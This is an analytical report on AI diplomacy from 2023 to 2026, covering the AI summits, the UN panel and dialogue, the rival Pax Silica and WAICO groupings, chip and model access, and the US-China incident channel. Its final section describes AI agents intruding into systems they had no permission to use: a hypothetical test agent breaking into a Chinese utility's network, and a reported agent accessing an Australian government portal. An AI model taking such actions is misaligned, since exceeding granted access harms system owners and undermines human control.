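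In Seoul, companies had promised to publish how they measure and limit severe risks. Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that companies in New Delhi promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve AI's performance in under-represented languages.

Perrigo describes China as "all but absent" from the New Delhi summit. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, and Perrigo calls China India's strategic adversary. Either could explain the low turnout, and there is no sign that India excluded China. At Bletchley, by contrast, a vice-minister led a Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session. China's endorsement in New Delhi is poor evidence that it was interested in the summit, because a government can endorse a text without sending anyone to discuss it.

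The United States took part more actively, but mostly to promote American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, offered to help other countries build their own AI capacity with American chips and models. He also told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation while rejecting international rules and new governing bodies.

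### Did removing content buy agreement?

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries and two regional bodies on Canada's list | 90 countries and two organisations on India's undated list |
| Catastrophic risk | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Commitments | Develop national policies, support shared research, meet again in 2024 | Start the UN panel and dialogue | No specific commitment |
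| Follow-up body | No permanent body; an international scientific report | Public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and research |
| United States | Signed | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Endorsed |

At first sight, India won American endorsement by leaving out the Paris statement's references to human rights, gender equality and international governance. The New Delhi text instead includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. If signing the Paris statement would have caused the US government political trouble at home, the New Delhi text removed most of that risk.

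This explanation does not work for safety. Governments dropped catastrophic risk from the Paris statement, and the United States still refused to sign. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named catastrophic risk, so it did not need the subject removed in order to sign. Nobody has tested whether the Trump administration would sign a summit statement that named such risks but contained no commitments on governance.

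Last-minute bargaining did not strip the New Delhi text of commitments. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft from 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met, and it differs from the final version only in small corrections. That draft was itself a revision, so India may have given up stronger wording earlier, or it may never have proposed any.

Britain's decisions are harder to explain by the wording of the declarations. It had complained in Paris about vague language on global governance and national security, yet it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contained even less on both. Britain made the same choice as the United States in both years, though this does not prove that it was following Washington.

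The change of host is another explanation. The summits have no fixed agenda, and India wanted to talk about access to AI, jobs and economic development. Many of the new endorsers are developing countries with similar interests. On this account, the focus moved away from safety because a larger and different group discussed what mattered to it, not because governments dropped safety to gain signatures.

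### The UN scientific panel

No host country controls who attends the UN General Assembly, so a rival cannot be excluded, and a government that disagrees can demand a vote. In September 2024 the Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on how to govern it. It settled the details by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not demand a vote on this resolution, although at the same meeting it demanded one on a different text and cast the only vote against it.

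The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two of them to share a nationality or an employer and requires all of them to disclose conflicts of interest. Their one annual report summarizes existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They cannot study military uses of AI.

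The Assembly then had to appoint the experts, and by 12 February 2026 the American position had hardened. The US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

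Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue.

In the terms of the joining inequality, a state gives up almost nothing by joining the panel, which imposes no constraints and exposes no secrets because it reviews published work. The United States objected to the UN having any role at all, which its representative presented as a matter of sovereignty. Nine days after voting against the panel, the United States was on India's list of endorsers, having accepted a text with no institution behind it.

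### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. It is open to all 193 UN members, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The United States attended at working level. Its speaker, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

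Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In the preliminary report they presented at the meeting, the panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, also highlight the panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

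The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the idea that the broad summits moved away from safety because of what most governments wanted, not only because Washington or Beijing objected.

Governments did not negotiate a joint declaration. The resolution asks the two co-chairs, in this case the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, to write a summary. They found four areas of emerging agreement, as listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

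- AI could do much for development, provided that countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas directly concerns catastrophic risk, and none contains a prohibition. A group of civil society organisations had wanted the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

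The meeting's most practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes Costa Rica's proposal for a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Countries would use the same terms, classify risks in comparable ways, report incidents in a common format, and test models in several languages. A country could adopt these measures without American or Chinese consent, but Chatham House accepts that the scheme could not constrain either power.

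Tanner and colleagues report mixed views from a group of policy specialists who met later that month. Several saw the dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the rules, and thought the panel had brought safety and security into a UN debate that had focused on capacity. Others found the discussion abstract. The group doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much without cooperation between the United States and China on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models.

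The dialogue's future is also uncertain. Its second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more demanding task than the first because its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly will then review the 2024 agreement behind the dialogue and may decide whether the dialogue and the panel continue.

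### A proposal for two tracks

A week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), working with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, proposed separating the summits' two purposes. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, they argued that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable AI systems, and they feared that the summits would lose that focus as they grew.

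**Track 1** would cover the governance of advanced AI. States would qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts, or regulation. The suggested members are the EU and 15 countries: the ten from the Bletchley testing plan, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

Leading AI companies would have observer status. The members would choose topics through a steering committee and concentrate any political declaration on this track.

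Track 2 would cover AI's benefits to the public and its wider effects on society. The host would set the agenda and invite many more countries, and the steering committee could suggest others.

The proposal also includes a small permanent staff and technical meetings between summits. Hosts would be chosen two years in advance, and only Track 1 members could vote or bid.

The criteria matter most for China. At Bletchley, the testing plan limited cooperation to governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Velasco and colleagues dropped the condition about interests, so China qualifies on the same basis as the United States. Three of the memo's authors work at research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, including Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel. Authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, and the list of members was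 only a suggestion.

The authors raise several objections to their own proposal. Separating advanced AI from other AI could create artificial divisions, and the core group could look like a club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. Fair criteria would be hard to agree on, and strict rules might put off leaders who like to shape their own summit. They reply that advanced AI has distinctive risks and that poorer countries already have the UN and other bodies for broader issues. This is only partly convincing, because an accident with an advanced system could also harm countries outside Track 1. The suggested members include no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes.

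The proposal also faces a difficulty because it keeps both rivals in the small group. Downs and colleagues argue that small agreements can be deeper because they leave out the states most likely to cheat or resist. A core group with both the United States and China could still agree only to what the more reluctant of the two would accept. It could have better-informed discussions than a summit of 90 countries, but its smaller size would not by itself produce stronger commitments.

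It is also unclear whether the United States and China both want such a forum. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that companies build frontier AI almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest of the world. This supports having a small group, but it also explains why the United States might see no need for a group of 16.

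On 15 July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) renewed the proposal in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They welcomed wider participation and the naming of hosts up to 2028, but found that the summits still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host, and temporary staff. They argued that public engagement should not come at the expense of work on frontier AI. The Paris and New Delhi texts support this concern, since neither contains anything specific about the most capable systems. The three Beijing and Shanghai authors are not among the 14 people named on the update, perhaps only because a smaller group wrote it.

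### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN dialogue in New York. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, says the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and to encourage its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit and attract important participants.

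Swiss officials began consulting early. In April 2026 senior diplomats co-moderated an invitation-only roundtable with people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events, is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

Alanoca and Okolo want the Swiss to go further by involving civil society in designing the agenda, choosing dates that suit people from different regions, and helping participants with visas and costs. They criticise the New Delhi summit for giving prominence to technology executives while leaving critics on the margins. Their demand for openness does not rule out a separate meeting on advanced AI, but it would make a closed one harder to defend.

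BAKOM's plans, published in August 2026, do not include a separate track for advanced AI, though they leave room to respond to new developments. Switzerland could add one without waiting for the series to adopt formal rules, because hosts still decide whom to invite and what to discuss. In 2025, Velasco and colleagues recommended neutral venues to keep the major AI powers at the table. Yet their list of suggested Track 1 members does not include Switzerland, so it could not have bid to host under their proposed rules.

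## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization: two competing groups

On 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of governments that cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and data centres behind AI. In July China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the other's group, and in August a trade publication reported that Washington was about to tell other governments to choose between them.

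### How Pax Silica grew

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists nine founders because it includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which signed later. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD took part as guests.

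The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* recognised that reliable supply chains are "indispensable to our mutual economic security", according to the Lithuanian government's copy of the text. The declaration is non-binding and has no mechanism for implementing its principles.

| Joined | Governments |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
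| By late January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU |

The January date comes from the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, and the February date from Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Tanner and colleagues list the ten that joined in June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists nine, perhaps because the Dutch signed two days before the others were announced.

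By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), so the table is missing five. The Philippines and Sweden are probably two of them. The Philippines has agreed to build an industrial hub as part of the initiative, and according to press reports, Sweden was expected to sign the group's next declaration.

Joining Pax Silica did not end members' disputes with Washington. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reports that in the week the Netherlands signed, its government was also lobbying against an American bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The declaration was non-binding and constrained the Dutch very little, but the bill could have cost ASML, their most valuable listed company,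 part of its business.

Political opposition at home can be much stronger in a country that hosts a project. In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have formed a network against Pax Silica, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). They object to a planned manufacturing and data hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and opponents say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

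### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the US State Department's release, partly reproduced in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The number is nine in some headlines because they count only America's partners.

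These are exactly the seven founders of Pax Silica and the three governments that had joined by February. They signed at a "Founders Retreat", so the State Department may not have invited the later members. The retreat took place days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen.

The ten governments agreed on which assets they want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's rules against outside access to these assets, and for less dependence on any one supplier.

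The Pax Silica signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of the technology itself. But they created no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). They also have no common list of controlled technologies and no joint system of export restrictions on China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

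Signing therefore requires almost nothing at first. The shared definitions may matter more later, because governments that wanted a common control list would first have to agree on what counts as sensitive. The breadth of those definitions also worries some EU members, which fear that US rules could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy.

The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the same week. It is unclear whether they did. On 24 November a Chinese state newspaper still described the signatories as the United States and nine others.

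The declaration addresses economic coercion, "non-market" practices and unauthorised transfers of technology, all frequent American complaints about China, though it does not name the country. A separate text, the Paris Declaration, covers AI safety. The Dutch government published it five days earlier (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)).

### The money behind it

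In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine from public records how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The most concrete project is the Silicon Highway, a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. Customs officers would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to pick out the risky ones and let trusted shippers through faster. The United States has offered up to $50 million, and the system could expand to other Pax Silica economies if the pilot works. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

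If the system works, members would get faster trade, which outsiders could not copy by reading a published text. Members would also reveal more about themselves, because the system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and commercial shipping records. It is not settled who could see these records or how a company wrongly left off the trusted list could appeal.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

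WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and its founders invoke the principles of the UN Charter. That makes it more formal than Pax Silica, though not necessarily more demanding. Besides China, its reported founders include Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, and no major Western democracy signed.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) aims to help developing countries build and use AI by providing training and access to computing power and data. At the conference, Xi offered people from developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and proposed cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The training places average 1,000 a year, which is not many for all developing countries combined. As of summer 2026, WAICO had not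 yet produced its first substantial work programme.

It is unclear whether outsiders can still join, and on what terms. China addressed its original proposal to all states, so Western governments may have stayed away by choice. But it is not known which of them China invited to the signing, so some may have been excluded. Graylin and colleagues suggest observer status as a less demanding way for outsiders to take part, and they were watching for any member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to ask for it.

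The report sets out two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive interpretation, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN's dialogue on AI produces anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO would do much the same work as a global AI fund that Guterres has proposed, so the two could be combined. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part of the report, thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions and the complementary one is right about what WAICO would do. He recommends that other countries engage with it, because a boycott would leave China to lead on an issue that most governments put first.

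### Access to chips

Membership in these groups matters largely because governments cannot all buy the same technology. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the US government can decide who gets them.

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three tiers:

- **First tier:** the United States and 18 close allies, which could import advanced AI chips with few limits.
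- **Second tier:** most other countries, which faced caps on the number of chips they could import.
- **Third tier:** China, Russia and about two dozen states in all, mostly under American arms embargoes, which could not import them.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, saying that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier.

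Pax Silica's membership does not follow those tiers. Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom had been in the first tier, but Israel, Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had been in the second. So half the governments that signed in San Francisco had faced caps under the withdrawn rule. Membership does not entitle them to any number of chips, but it gives them a forum with the government that issues the licences. WAICO reportedly had ten founders besides China. Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Venezuela had been in the third tier, and the other six in the second.

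American policy on China has not consistently become stricter. In December 2025, four days before Pax Silica's launch, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, to approved customers in China. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department was working on a replacement for the tier rule and aimed to finish it by the end of September. In Congress, supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act wanted to write tighter controls on chip exports to China into law.

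Chinese engineers told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies still train their most advanced models mostly on recent Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad. The US government therefore has a reason to care which group a country with large data centres belongs to, even if that country makes no chips.

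### Access to models

Access to the strongest American models is a newer bargaining tool. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced models from companies such as Anthropic (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). They did not settle its terms there.

Their interest was understandable, because a partner that builds its public services on American models would want some assurance that Washington won't cut it off. Two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues also cite a July article by Cameron Kerry, one of their co-authors, who argued that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting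 American AI.

The scheme might create another membership list. Canada, France and Italy belong to the G7 but are not named members of Pax Silica, although the EU is. India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are in Pax Silica but not the G7.

China has had less to withhold because many of its best models are free to download, so governments can use them without joining WAICO. In July, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and chip technology. Chinese laboratory heads told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models, so the plan may be narrow, or officials may disagree about it. If Beijing does restrict its strongest models, WAICO's members might get access that others do not, which would make membership matter more.

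### A broad statement, then a letter

At the June 2026 Pax Silica summit in Washington, the United States and 34 other governments signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. Governments outside the group could also sign. Bahrain was not a member but signed (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026).

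In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published in full by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They also plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and models that countries need to run AI. The text doesn't mention China or forbid signatories from joining other groups.

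Pax Silica has layers of its own. The statement on AI opportunities had 35 signatories, the Pax Silica Declaration 25, and the San Francisco Declaration ten. The San Francisco signatories also agreed to the most, including shared definitions and working groups. This pattern fits the theory of Downs and colleagues but only weakly supports it, because none of the three texts is binding and the organisers chose who came to San Francisco.

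In August the State Department reportedly tried to make the widest layer exclusive. ChinaTechNews (2026), a trade publication, reported on 16 August that the department had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories, and that Washington was "set to inform" countries that they must choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework. The short article does not make clear whether the department sent the letter.

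Such a letter would add a condition that nobody had accepted in June. In the joining inequality, it would raise the constraints on governments that had already signed without being able to take it into account. The number that complied would depend on what Washington could take away. The statement itself promises them little, so a serious threat would have to involve chips, models or investment. Governments might also be slower to sign the next American text if they expected new conditions to follow.

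### Beijing's objection and Washington's defence

China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration the next day. Its spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed and exclusive circles. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, warns that supply chains built only around American allies would cost more and slow development. It cites an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's own chipmakers grow.

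Washington defends Pax Silica by arguing that no country can secure these supply chains alone. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. He thought San Francisco mattered because the participants accepted shared responsibility for securing them. American officials also deny that partners lose their independence. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

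Helberg's argument is stronger for supply chains than it would be for safety. A government that fears China could cut off its rare earths, the metals in many electronic parts, needs another supplier, because buying them from China through a larger group would not reduce that risk. Such a group is meant to exclude the rival, whereas a network of testing institutes could work with China as a member. China has the same worry about American export controls.

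Beijing is considering export controls on its own best models, which weakens its complaint about exclusive circles. Its economic argument has some support from Graylin, who is not a Chinese official. He concludes that American controls impose real costs and that Chinese companies have not cleanly evaded them at the frontier, but he thinks China has adapted enough that tightening them further would achieve less and cost more.

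### Who is in both

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2025, Washington | July 2026, Shanghai |
| Form | Non-binding declarations | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Size | 7 at the start, 25 by August 2026 | 29 founding signatories |
| Subject | Chips, minerals, energy, infrastructure | AI training, computing power and data for developing countries |
| Benefits on offer | Investment, faster customs checks, possibly better access to technology | Training places, cooperation centres |
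| Rival power | China is outside | The United States is outside |

Kazakhstan is the only state that appears among both the named members of Pax Silica and the reported founders of WAICO, though there could be others, since reports name only 11 of WAICO's 29 founders. It joined the American group in June 2026 and signed the Chinese-led agreement about three weeks later, and neither group has asked much of it. Its large mineral reserves make it useful to Pax Silica, and because it borders both China and Russia, it has good reasons to avoid offending any major power.

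According to Science and Technology Daily, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS found that many middle powers are not choosing sides in the debate over AI regulation "but are joining everything". The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion because it suggests that American pressure is failing, and its reporters don't mention the report's figures or method.

The known memberships only partly support the claim. Many countries combine broad agreements with membership in one of the two rival groups. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and then helped found WAICO. Pakistan, another founder of WAICO, endorsed the 2026 text on military AI in Spain. India belongs to Pax Silica and hosted a summit whose declaration China endorsed. But only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and it did so before a letter was reported in August.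 Kazakhstan is therefore the obvious test of whether Washington would force countries to choose between the two groups.

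## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The smallest AI agreement has two members, the United States and China. Pax Silica, the network of safety institutes and the allied cyber agencies are also fairly small, but each leaves China out. One possible reason, from the theory of Downs and colleagues, is that a group can require more of its members when it excludes the states most likely to cheat. Talks between Washington and Beijing cannot exclude the rival. Small membership alone has not made their agreement deep. By early December 2026, the two governments had written down only a sentence about nuclear weapons, a plan for regular talks and a plan for a warning line.

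### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from American export controls. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, called the attempt "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which let each side arrive with its own idea of the agenda.

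Better preparation might not have been enough. Chinese diplomats may have fully understood the American agenda but wanted concessions on export controls in return for discussing it. Both accounts come from American analysts, and a Chinese analyst might explain the failure differently. There was no second round, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for the next two years.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

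On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The talks may have done so, but they took place six months earlier, and the leaders could have agreed on this point without them.

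The statement is shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because neither government had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. It also includes no way to check compliance. It was valuable because the two countries took the same public position on a military use of AI. A year later, neither country supported the UN General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems.

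Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the statement, and China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing risks and agree on red lines. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Britain, France and Russia all voted against the Assembly's text, so a version they would adopt would probably have to stay close to the Lima wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

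### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen weeks.

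Bessent also doubted that China would be willing to talk if it were leading in AI, and said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work "and then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

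By July, Chinese state media and commentators were giving the opposite explanation. According to Asia Times (2026), they said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. Neither explanation is good evidence of why the two governments agreed to meet, but each government can lower its political cost at home (P in the joining inequality) by presenting the talks as the rival's idea.

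The talks were the first on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

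The United States proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the US kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not answered by the next day. The two governments announced an agreement within the week. Leaving out export controls, which had divided the delegations in Geneva, may have helped.

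Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that included a dialogue and an incident channel, and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

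### Two versions of the September agreement

The passages on AI are short. The comparison below uses the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
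| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | To establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | To establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The wording is otherwise so similar that officials probably settled one text and each side then changed the vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The State Council's version neither uses the term nor mentions that agreement.

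The difference would be trivial if everyone used "superintelligence" as Trump does, to mean AI in general. Most researchers use it for a system far more capable than any human, and no one is sure that such a system exists. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could therefore argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. Neither government has shown any sign of intending this, but a shared definition would remove the temptation to do so.

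Officials from the two countries also described the dialogue's purpose differently. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, stressed its limits, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A channel between two governments fits that position more easily than a UN panel does, because it creates no body above them.

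### What the channel is for

Bessent gave the fullest description in a speech in New York on 10 November. Each government could use the channel to warn the other immediately if one of its own models caused serious trouble, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In the wider dialogue, he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them.

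A rapid warning could help prevent an AI malfunction from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The Chinese engineers see an intrusion from the United States and cannot tell whether it is a runaway test or an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that governments could misread malfunctioning AI systems in this way. A call from Washington during the intrusion would offer another explanation and perhaps a way to stop it. AI agents have already entered systems they had no permission to use, including an Australian government portal that an OpenAI agent accessed in June 2026.

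The Australian case also shows how much the two governments have left open:

- **What triggers a warning.** Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The American proposal in September covered threats to national security, but it is unclear whose security has to be at stake. An American model that broke into an Australian system might or might not lead to a call to Beijing.
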